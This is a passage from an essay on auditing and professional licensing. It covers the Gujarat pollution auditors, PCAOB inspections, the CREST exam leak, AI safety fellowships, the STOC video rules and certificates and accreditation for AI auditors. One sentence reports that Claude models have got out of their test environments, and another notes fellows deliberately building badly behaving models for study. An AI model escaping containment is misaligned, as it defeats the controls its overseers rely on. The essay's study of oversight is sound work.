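- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system, so the researchers could see how far ordinary audit reports differed from the truth.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's chimney. The engineers found that 59 per cent did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where a plant would look ordinary and still be legal. Random mistakes would also have produced some readings that were too high.

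Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The biggest reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it knew how much they polluted.

Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully on the plants the researchers had assigned to them, but kept submitting false readings for the plants that paid them directly. So these auditors knew how to measure pollution, and more training would not have changed what they wrote.

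The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each one contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without back-checks, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee could skip the plant visit. Back-checks alone might deter false reports even if clients still paid their auditors. The higher fee may also have mattered, since some auditors had been charging less than a real audit cost. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment throughout the state.

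The experiment suggests that certifying the competence of auditors in other fields would also protect the public only from honest mistakes. A certificate may make a false report more damaging, because readers trust the report more. A licence can discourage dishonesty if the authority that grants it also detects bad work and revokes the licence. The New York regents had the power to revoke licences from 1896, but Gujarat's regulator could hardly use that power well until somebody repeated the measurements.

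The six AI companies in the White House accord have promised to hire their own auditors, which would put them in much the same position as the Gujarat plants under the old system. The share of them hiding violations could be lower than Gujarat's 59 per cent, because an AI auditor may have more clients to choose from or a more valuable reputation to lose. But checking an AI auditor is likely to be harder. An engineer can check a plant's audit by putting a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later, whereas a second AI auditor may have to repeat months of interviews and tests on a model that has since changed.

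### Inspections of audit firms

A regulator can also let companies choose their auditors and then inspect the audits itself. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which some proposals would copy for AI auditing. Companies still pay the firms that audit them, but PCAOB inspectors visit those firms, review some of their finished audits and report any in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

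Before the PCAOB existed, accounting firms reviewed one another. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* compared the results of those reviews and of the PCAOB's inspections with several signs of audit quality, such as whether a client later had to correct its accounts and whether the auditor was willing to warn that a client might go out of business. The PCAOB's reports distinguished better auditors from worse ones, but there was no evidence that the firms' reviews of each other did. Accountants were able to judge each other's work, but they may have been reluctant to criticise a firm that might review them next.

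It is harder to show that inspections make audits better. An early study, *The effect of PCAOB inspections on Big 4 audit quality* (Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia, 2011), measured abnormal accruals among clients of the four largest accounting firms. Abnormal accruals are bookkeeping adjustments larger than a company's business would explain, and managers can use them to improve reported profits. They fell in the year after the first inspection and again after the second. But Congress had changed many other rules at about the same time, and executives had just watched Enron collapse, so inspections may not explain the whole decline.

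*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found some improvement in audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. When inspectors found more deficiencies in these audits, the audit firms then told more clients that their controls were inadequate. The extra criticism went to clients whose accounts did contain errors, so the firms were not just being harsher to please the inspectors. The paper notes that earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improved audits in the United States, and that the profession considered them largely ineffective.

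The most convincing comparison comes from outside the United States. Foreign companies with shares on American markets also need auditors whom the PCAOB can inspect, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compared auditors in those countries with auditors in countries that allowed inspections. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that clients might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in controls. Their clients appeared to manipulate profits less. Before inspections began, the two groups had looked alike.

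Lamoreaux, Mowchan and Zhang (2023), in *Does Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Regulatory Enforcement Deter Low-Quality Audits?*, found that offices of large firms improved their audits after the PCAOB announced a penalty that named another office of the same firm. Investors and lenders also seem to respond to inspection reports. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* found that companies raised new outside capital worth 1.4 per cent of their assets after their auditor received a report with no deficiencies. The effect was larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors.

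So inspections probably improve audits, especially where nobody was checking before. These studies provide weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because regulators did not choose at random which auditors to inspect, and researchers had to infer audit quality from its consequences.

### Security testers and the leaked examination

Both companies and individuals can hold credentials in penetration testing, which means breaking into clients' computers with permission. CREST, one of the two organisations that matter most in Britain, is a non-profit that accredits testing companies after checking things such as their methods and how they protect clients' data. It also examines individual testers at several levels. At the higher levels, candidates must answer questions and attack a network built for the examination within a time limit.

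Under the CHECK scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves companies to test the systems of government departments and other public bodies. An approved company needs team leaders and members who have passed recognised examinations and hold security clearance, which is partly a test of character. Private businesses can hire testers without CHECK approval, so it works much like a licence for sensitive government work but only as a certification elsewhere.

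In August 2020 CREST learned that files about two of its certified-tester examinations, in infrastructure and in web applications, had appeared on Dropbox and GitHub. Either examination could then qualify someone to lead a CHECK team. According to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal*, there were hundreds of files, including duplicates, and CREST considered 25 of them a problem. The files included examination notes and training material from NCC Group, a large British security company that belonged to CREST.

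Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* described one file that offered a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time". According to the file, readers should book this practice copy through a manager before sitting the real examination. CREST first said the material was mainly internal training documents and did not affect the integrity of its current examinations.

Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that the investigation took a year and that the NCSC carried out its own. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" for what its employees had done. NCC Group emphasised the findings that the activity had not continued after 2014 and that there was no evidence the company had known about or approved of it, or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

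The last finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because a candidate who practised on a copy of the examination may type the same commands as one who worked out the attack himself. Several years later, no one could tell the two apart from a list of who passed. The leak shows that some testers thought the practical examination was predictable enough to be worth copying, but it does not prove that unqualified people became certified.

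A practical test, in which the candidate does the job in front of the examiner, is harder to cheat than a written one only if the job is new to him. A penetration tester's main skill is finding weaknesses that nobody has told him about. If he already knows which computer on the practice network has the weak password, the examination mostly tests his memory. The Paris arts masters hardly had this problem, since they wanted students to know the set books.

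Testing companies have a reason to help their staff remember exam material, because they need certified employees to win CHECK work and lose time and money on each failed attempt. CREST also has a conflict of interest, because its members, such as NCC Group, employ the people it examines. The leak led British security testers to argue about how close CREST and NCC Group were.

CREST could keep the task secret until exam day, as the law doctors of Bologna did, by building a new network for every sitting or at least moving the weaknesses around. But even skilled people need a long time to build a new network, and it is difficult to make each one equally hard.

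## Attempts to license researchers and software engineers, 1986 to 2026

Accountants and penetration testers sell their work to clients, and a credential helps clients choose. Many researchers have no clients, and nobody knows in advance what they will find. Britain nevertheless requires licences for experiments on living animals.

The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* protects vertebrates and, since 2013, octopuses and their relatives. According to the University of Leeds, scientific work that may cause such an animal pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm is unlawful without three licences. An establishment licence covers the place, a project licence covers the programme of research, and a personal licence covers each person who carries out procedures. Until amendments took effect in January 2013, the place needed only a certificate. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry,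 issues all three licences in England, Scotland and Wales.

### Three licences for one experiment

Suppose a doctoral student wants to test whether a new drug reduces pain in mice after surgery. Her university must hold an establishment licence and appoint people to several named posts, including a vet and an officer in charge of training. Her supervisor applies for a project licence, which sets out the purpose of the research, the techniques and a limit on how much the mice may suffer. Officials weigh the likely harm against the likely benefit before granting it.

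The student needs a personal licence that lists which procedures she may carry out, on which species and where. According to the University of Nottingham's *Personal Licences*, she must first take an accredited course on the species and a further course in surgery. To work with rabbits later, she would need a course on rabbits too. Under University of Cambridge guidance, she also needs the project licence holder's consent to work on the project.

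A new licence holder works under supervision until her supervisor and the training officer are satisfied that she is competent. Unlike the Paris bachelor, who practised before he received his licence, she has to get hers first, because practising on a live mouse without one would be a crime.

The Home Office's *Conditions in personal licences* gives the licence holder primary responsibility for the welfare of every animal she has operated on. She may not carry out a procedure that might cause severe pain if the pain is likely to last and nobody can relieve it. She therefore cannot use her supervisor's approval as an excuse.

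If mice suffer more than the project licence allows, the researcher's supervisor has 72 hours to tell the Home Office, and cannot keep those animals alive without its permission. The Home Office's *Research and testing using animals* sets out these rules and describes audits of licensed establishments. Inspectors cannot watch every operation, and the Home Office expects licence holders to report their own breaches, so a scientist who hides one may well go undetected.

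*The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* let a minister revoke a licence or change its terms when it appears that the holder has broken the Act or a condition of the licence. The holder has a right to argue against a proposed revocation. If animals need protection urgently, the minister can suspend the licence at once for up to three months.

The Act shows that a government can license researchers, at least when their work involves something an inspector can recognise. An official can find out whether somebody operated on a mouse, in which building and under which licence. The student needs no licence to think about pain, analyse another scientist's measurements or publish her results. Her personal licence shows that she can handle a mouse, but it doesn't assess her ideas. The project licence gives officials more control over the research itself, because they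 decide whether it is worth the suffering.

### An examination with 81 candidates

American states license professional engineers to do work such as approving the plans for a bridge. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers in this way. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists, opposed the idea. Its council decided in 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. Software engineers did not yet agree on a body of knowledge that examiners could test, so a licence might give the public false confidence.

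Texas at first had no software examination. It licensed some people on their experience alone until 2006, then required candidates to pass an examination in another branch of engineering. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018), a consortium of engineering societies and the Texas board had the software examination ready in 2013. The consortium worked with NCEES, the national council that runs engineering examinations. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reported that ten licensing boards had written letters in support.

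Only 81 candidates took the software engineering examination over five sittings, and just 19 people registered for April 2018, according to NCEES. The council reviews any examination with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. After reviewing this one, it decided to discontinue it and held the last sitting in April 2019.

One obstacle was that candidates first had to pass an examination in the fundamentals of engineering. IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation that had helped to develop the software examination, said that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for the fundamentals examination. It recommended the existing computer engineering examination to those who were prepared. The software and computer engineering examinations had therefore been drawing candidates from the same small group of eligible people.

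Most programmers also had no use for the licence. State laws generally exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, and companies willingly hired programmers without a licence. The accountant's certificate became much more valuable once the law let only certified accountants audit public companies. If a state had let only licensed engineers approve the software in radiotherapy machines, manufacturers would have paid their staff to qualify, even if the examination was poor.

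A small examination is also hard to run well. With about 16 candidates at a sitting, examiners can hardly tell whether a low pass rate means the exam was too hard or the candidates were weak.

### How people become AI safety researchers

Researchers who study how to prevent harm from AI systems need no licence. Some have a doctorate in machine learning or a related subject. Others join an AI company as engineers and learn research on the job. A growing number come through fellowships in which an experienced researcher supervises them for a few months. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes for people outside the usual routes. Most of these programmes require neither a doctorate nor publications in machine learning.

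MATS is a non-profit that runs one of the larger fellowships, mainly in Berkeley, California, and London. *Summer 2026* describes an intake of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows work full-time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. They submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. In recent intakes, about 80 per cent of fellows who applied to continue for another six to twelve months were accepted. For the autumn programme, MATS offered $5,000 a month, housing and meals, and $8,000 a month for computing.

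*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the summer admissions, reports that 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 per cent, received offers. AI models screened and scored the applications, 804 applicants reached mentor review, and the mentors ranked 189. Applicants could not use AI to write their applications unless a particular test allowed it.

A companion analysis, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), compared earlier applications with the ratings that mentors later gave. A commercial coding test predicted admission fairly well. A successful applicant outscored an unsuccessful one 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among those admitted, the score had almost no relation to the mentor's rating.

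That does not prove the test useless, because only people who got in received ratings, and those with low scores had presumably shown other strengths. The ratings are also crude, because mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to do so on all of them. Still, everything in the applications together explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the intake. Certificates had been a similarly poor guide to the quality of New York's teachers.

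MATS counts 527 alumni and says that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Most of them probably wanted such work before they applied, so the fellowship does not account for the whole figure. In a voluntary alumni survey, 32 people said MATS had helped by improving their skills, 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A fellowship is therefore partly a credential, though nobody needs one to do the work.

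Anthropic runs its own four-month fellowship. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35 per cent of fellows from past intakes joined the company full-time. It also has a residency for professors, founders and senior engineers from other technical fields, who need no background in machine learning. Anthropic pays these residents at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

These programmes resemble apprenticeships. A newcomer works on a real problem beside someone who already does the job and who can see how he reasons when an experiment fails. He is paid, unlike a Paris bachelor, but no body of masters votes on him and he receives no licence at the end. Outsiders judging his ability often ask who his mentor was, as they did with students in Abelard's Paris.

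The mentor's employer also matters, because developers propose many of the research projects and hire many of the fellows. This is a sensible way to train researchers for those companies, but it could create a conflict of interest if a former fellow later had to audit the company that trained him or one where he hoped to work.

### When a paper no longer shows understanding

Over 65 per cent of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. Since the printed dissertation became the usual proof of research training in Germany, strangers have judged researchers by their writing, a method that depends on researchers understanding what they wrote.

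AI has weakened that assumption. The computer scientist Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, writes that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in mathematics within a few weeks. Weinberg (2026), in *The Future Currency of Achievement in Human Philosophy*, quotes the Toronto philosopher Jonathan Weisberg as saying that AI, with a little human guidance, can produce in a few hours the kind of paper that makes up 95 per cent of what philosophy journals publish. Both are personal estimates. But AI has also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, describes mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists as both fascinated and uneasy.

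The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because its programme committee feared that authors would come to the conference unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says that people can now generate papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems, the area or why anyone cared about them.

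The committee also worried about the number of submissions. STOC had received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. *STOC 2027 Submissions* lists 1,665, even though the new rules limited each author to five. The committee notes that submissions also grew at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

STOC now publishes submissions with their authors' names so that authors are accountable for their work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Under the call for papers, every listed author must be human and is responsible for the submission.

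For each paper, at least one author must also send a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to be visible and to give the talk personally, but allow AI to help prepare it. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

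Like a medieval disputation, the video requires an author to explain his work aloud to people who know the subject. But a disputation was live, and an opponent could press the candidate on whatever he seemed to be avoiding. A STOC author can record the talk alone, start again after a mistake and read from a script that an AI model wrote, and no one interrupts to ask why a step is true. Only one author has to give the talk, so his coauthors may understand none of the paper.

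Medieval disputations were also public, while STOC will not release the videos, so outsiders can read the paper but cannot judge whether its author understood it. STOC has brought back something like the printed dissertation and oral examination that Mommsen demanded, except that no examiner asks questions.

The theorist Lance Fortnow broadly accepted the video rule in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026). He thought it would check that at least one author understood the paper and discourage people from submitting papers generated from a few prompts. In his view, reviewers could probably recognise an AI-written script, and a fully artificial video of an author would cost too much, at least for now. He was more worried that reviewers would mark down non-native English speakers.

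Universities have a related problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026) points out in *How Will We Judge?* that a department cannot easily tell what an author contributed to a paper written with AI. Authors can disclose how they used AI, but they will word their disclosures carefully once their jobs depend on them. Recommendation letters do not help much either, because many now seem to come from AI models. MATS partly avoids this by sending referees its own questions instead of asking for letters.

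Fortnow quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty recommending that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also recommends that committees test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand those works, for example through a "chalk talk", in which candidates explain their research at a board.

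Some European hiring committees already follow the first recommendation. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, says that every one she has served on asked applicants to submit three papers. This limit stops candidates from gaining an advantage through quantity, but it cannot show who had the ideas in the papers. The chalk talk can, if the committee interrupts and asks questions, and it is the closest of these proposals to a disputation. It takes hours of experts' time, so a department can use it for five finalists, but a conference could not use it for 1,665 papers.

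The same change affects the selection of AI safety researchers. In the MATS intakes before summer 2026, an applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor of their later ratings from mentors. Most of those publications probably date from a time when writing a paper took more skill, so publication records may become less informative. A mentor who watches a fellow work for three months has better evidence, but only about the few people who get a place.

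### Whether to license AI researchers

The best-known proposals for AI licences have centred on companies rather than individual researchers. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the development of the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an oversight body with a similar power.

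A personal licence could be modelled on the British law on animal experiments, covering certain dangerous experiments and leaving the rest of AI research alone. Some of Anthropic's fellows deliberately create models that behave badly, to study them. Others built AI agents that found two previously unknown security flaws and $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in programs that handle cryptocurrency. Anthropic does not require fellows to have a doctorate or earlier experience in machine learning. A government could require anyone planning such experiments to first take a course in containing AI systems, complete a period of supervised practice and promise to report accidents quickly.

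The argument for such a licence is that a careless researcher may harm other people, for example if a model gets out of its test environment, as Claude models have done. A licence would at least identify who was responsible, and an authority could revoke it.

Opponents can reply that a government with this power might also use it to keep people out of AI research for other reasons. A researcher who had embarrassed a ministry by exposing faults in its software would need that government's permission to continue. Prussia used its power over university lecturers to remove the physicist Leo Arons, although nobody had complained about his physics. A narrow test of safe practice and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, but officials would still have some room to refuse people they disliked.

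Publication raises a separate difficulty, because in computer science the text itself may be dangerous. In the 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed an export licence to publish a program he had written. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that the licensing rules violated freedom of speech. The court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. The courts therefore never settled the question, but any American licence to publish AI research would probably meet the same challenge.

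Such a licence would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can visit the building where an animal researcher keeps the animals, but somebody who modifies a published AI model may need only rented computers, perhaps in another country, and the experiment may look like any other program. A licensing authority would mostly reach people at well-known laboratories, who are easy to find and whose employers can already supervise them.

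ACM's old objection also applies. Methods in AI safety change quickly, and examiners would struggle to agree on a syllabus that would still be useful two years later. If they required a degree in machine learning instead, they would exclude the physicists and mathematicians who have done well as fellows, much as the general engineering examination deterred competent programmers.

The alternative is to regulate frontier developers, as Illinois does. There are few of these companies, and their largest data centres are hard to hide. A government can hold a company responsible for an unsafe experiment without deciding which of its employees count as researchers. This approach misses small groups that modify published models, but a personal licence would probably miss most of them too.

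Under a scheme like the 1986 Act, a developer could need something like an establishment licence, and something like a project licence for its most dangerous experiments. Those two licences would provide most of the control and leave the company to train its own staff. A personal licence would mainly help with careless researchers who change jobs, since a new employer may not know why a recruit left the last company and could find out from a revoked licence.

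## Certificates and accreditation for AI auditors, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 anybody could use the title of AI auditor, and customers had little except reputation to judge an auditor by. New York's accountants had been in roughly the same position before the law of 1896.

Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini studied the new trade of AI auditing in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They listed 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work, surveyed 152 people from that group and interviewed ten industry leaders. The auditors had no common definition of an audit and no widely used standards. If a company announced an audit of its software, outsiders could not easily tell what the auditor had done, and a weak audit might make a biased system look respectable.

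The three researchers wanted governments to require independent audits against clear standards, and auditors to disclose their main findings so that others could review them. They were more cautious about credentials, recommending formal evaluation of auditors and, "potentially", accreditation.

### An audit law without a licence

New York City was already trying compulsory audits. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in late 2021, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

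The audit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a tool that screens job applications passes 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women. The auditor divides 45 by 60 and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.75 for women. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

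The city's rules disqualify auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. They do not require a degree, an examination or membership of a professional body, which seems reasonable for such a narrow calculation. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, as the polluting plants did in Gujarat.

The law's main problem was that few employers published audits, and licensing auditors would not have solved it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students examine 391 employers, and the students found published audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

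### Certificates for individuals

Several organisations now sell AI credentials to individuals. ISACA, a professional body for people who audit computer systems, offers Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). IEEE, the engineers' organisation, offers CertifAIEd, a professional certificate in AI ethics. O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, lists the renewal rule for ISACA's certificate in its entry *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*.

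| | Advanced in AI Audit | CertifAIEd Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | ISACA | IEEE |
| Entry | ISACA's main auditing certificate, or a listed accounting or internal-audit qualification and a role in IT audit or advice | One year of work experience using AI |
| Course | Optional | Required, taught or by self-study |
| Examination | On a computer, at a test centre or under remote supervision | One examination after the course |
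| Renewal | Every three years, by continuing education and without a new examination | Every three years |
| Finding faults in a working model | The issuer describes no such task | The issuer describes no such task |

ISACA's entry rule favours people who are already auditors. An accountant who advises on computer systems can sit the examination without ever having tested an AI model, but an engineer who has spent ten years breaking into AI models must first earn one of the listed qualifications.

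IEEE admits a much wider range of people and names human resources staff, insurance underwriters, lawyers and legislators among its intended customers. Its course covers accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. The course, examination and certificate cost $1,448 for a non-member who studies alone. IEEE offers a further certification for lead assessors.

ISACA markets its certificate by telling customers it will help them "become leaders in the emerging AI future", but does not support this with evidence that certificate holders find more problems than other auditors do. The certificates may still be useful, because an auditor needs to know what records a company should keep and which laws apply to it, and an ordinary examination can test that knowledge.

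A test of fault-finding would look more like the harder examinations for penetration testers. For example, an examiner could train a model to give safe advice about medicines except when a question mentions a particular brand, and give candidates a day to find the fault. Each sitting would need a new fault, because candidates could tell their colleagues about the old one, as some testers apparently did with the content of CREST's examination.

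The three-year renewal is an improvement on the medieval system, in which nobody re-examined a master. But continuing education shows only that a holder has kept attending courses, and AI changes a lot in three years. Somebody who qualified in late 2023 would have learned about chatbots and might now have to audit agents that work unsupervised for a day.

In September 2025 the British government found it hard to judge the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance, a broad term for checking whether AI systems can be trusted. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body. O*NET OnLine lists ISACA's certificate as accredited by the American National Standards Institute. That is some evidence that ISACA runs its examination properly, though the examination could still test the wrong skills.

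### ISO certificates for companies

A company that wants a certificate for the way it manages AI can use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. It covers an "AI management system", which means the policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to control its AI. Three parties take part:

- A company that builds or uses AI hires a certification body, which inspects the company and issues the certificate.
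- The certification body needs accreditation if it wants outsiders to trust its certificates.
- A national accreditation body grants that accreditation after checking the certification body's work.

The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited the American accounting firm Aprio, effective 24 April 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). The accreditation allows Aprio to certify its clients' management systems.

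A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including what their auditors should know about AI. It came out in 2025, about a year and a half after the first. A firm inspecting a chatbot company for certification to 42001 would have to follow 42006.

In September 2025 UKAS said that seven certification bodies were close to accreditation and 12 more were applying. The seven included the British Standards Institution (BSI) and Schellman, the firm run by Desai, who criticised the White House accord for not defining auditors. UKAS was watching certification bodies assess clients in Britain, the United States, China and India. Watching them work is a better test than a written examination, and it resembles the way Paris masters watched a bachelor teach.

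The company's certificate is still limited evidence about its products. If a firm sold an appointment-booking chatbot to hospitals, an auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 would check that somebody was responsible for the chatbot's risks, that the firm had assessed them and that staff recorded incidents. The firm could do all of this well and still sell a chatbot that revealed one patient's appointments to another. Sensiba, an accounting firm, makes a similar criticism of the standard. The criticism is correct, though Sensiba benefits from it because it also sells assessments of individual AI agents.

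### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a licence for auditors. Before a company can sell certain "high-risk" AI systems in the EU, a notified body must assess them. A notified body is a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has approved for the work and reported to the European Commission. An organisation without this approval cannot carry out the required assessment, however good its staff are.

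A notified body certifies a particular system, such as software in a medical device that looks for tumours in X-rays, and also examines how the manufacturer controls quality. The certificate does not cover the manufacturer's other AI systems.

Many high-risk systems need no outside assessor. Companies that make software for ranking job applicants, for example, assess it themselves. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do the same if they have fully applied official technical standards. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act, manufacturers of products such as lifts or toys can also avoid a notified body if existing product law allows it and they have applied standards that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

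The main duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the current dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and policing.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to a text from the Council of the EU, the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing whether systems complied were late. The EU had therefore required certificates before agreeing on enough rules for the people who would issue them.

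The EU has tried to fill the gap with notified bodies that already assess other products. A body approved for medical devices can now assess high-risk AI in those devices if an authority has already checked that it meets the AI Act's main requirements for independence and competence. The body must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and can often use a single application that also covers medical device law. The papal legate at Montpellier and the New York regents also made exceptions for existing practitioners, but those exceptions were permanent.

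The law's preamble gives the existing bodies their temporary power under this exception for 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power would lapse about six months before the duties for products begin. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying, and White & Case takes it to mean that these bodies can work while they wait for approval.

A notified body that has inspected pacemakers for twenty years knows how to check a manufacturer's records, but it may employ few people who can test a neural network. The Commission supervises the companies that develop general-purpose models such as Claude or Gemini, and notified bodies do not certify those models.

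### Britain's choice between people, methods and firms

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, compares three ways of improving AI audits. It reports that the British market for AI assurance has 524 companies and employs an estimated 12,500 people. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of tools for managing AI might use measurements that could cause harm.

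One option, which the department called professionalisation, was to certify or register individuals who had the right skills. Customers could then look for firms that employed certified staff, and people hoping to enter the field would know what to study.

Another option was to certify methods. A firm might, for example, earn a quality mark for how it tests a system for bias, so that customers would know what the test involved. But auditors often combine several methods to suit a client, and the best methods are still changing. A certificate might suggest that experts agreed when they did not, and a firm might hesitate to improve a certified method. The department also pointed to a certification scheme for secure computer products, in which approval took six months to a year on average. Small firms might not be able to afford such a long process.

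The last option was for UKAS to accredit whole firms. This would build on international standards, so it could help British firms win work abroad. The department thought that too few suitable standards existed, and that AI assurance firms' services varied too much for one set of requirements.

The department chose to start with individuals because it saw the most near-term potential there, and left methods and firms for later. But its reasons for waiting also apply to individuals, because ACM's objection to licensing software engineers holds for AI auditors too. The department partly accepted this, since it thought a regulated professional body might be premature and wanted to define the necessary skills first.

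Research for the department by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, shows why this is difficult. All AI auditors needed to understand risks, law and ethics, and the sector where a system would operate. Governance auditors needed more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who tested systems needed deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive or had little practical use.

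The department also noted that clients often withheld information from auditors, to protect commercial secrets or because they did not understand the risks. Even a qualified auditor needs access to the system and suitable methods. Esther Mallowah, who heads technology policy at the accountants' body ICAEW, said in ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that accountants could already apply an existing international standard to AI, but that people still disagreed about whether it was enough.

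In June 2026 the government set up a consortium to carry out the plan, initially for one year. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the founding members, which include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that had published its own recommendations for the profession in 2025.

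During its first year the consortium is to produce a description of the skills that different auditors need, a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* also promises guidance on the information that clients should give auditors. Unregistered people will still be able to work as auditors. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK expects a certification scheme to follow, probably beginning with AI auditors. techUK represents technology companies and leads the group that advises the consortium on behalf of industry.

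Like the guild masters of Paris, some members have relevant expertise but could also profit from the rules they are writing. BCS called for a register of AI assurance professionals before the government chose that option, and BSI already sells tests of algorithms and data.

The government also promised £11 million for new ways of testing advanced AI systems, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active in July. This money may matter as much as the register while testing methods are still so new.

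### Accreditation that someone could take away

Brundage and colleagues want to begin with the accreditation that Britain postponed. They are concerned with a narrower group, the auditors of the companies with the most advanced models, so they do not need one set of requirements for 524 firms.

Under the January 2026 proposal, organisations that evaluate AI would set up the accreditation programme, with its tiers and specialist endorsements. An audit would have to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Few auditors could assess all four well, so a small firm might earn an endorsement for checking whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and then work alongside a firm endorsed in computer security.

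Policymakers would create a separate "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Brundage and colleagues chose a non-profit partly because they want it to adapt as quickly as a private company. Government approval could slow the non-profit down, but without that approval developers might have little reason to accept its decisions.

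To help expose bad audits, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent, published studies of audit quality. The evidence on PCAOB inspections suggests such checks would probably help. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Such dependence was one of the problems in Gujarat.

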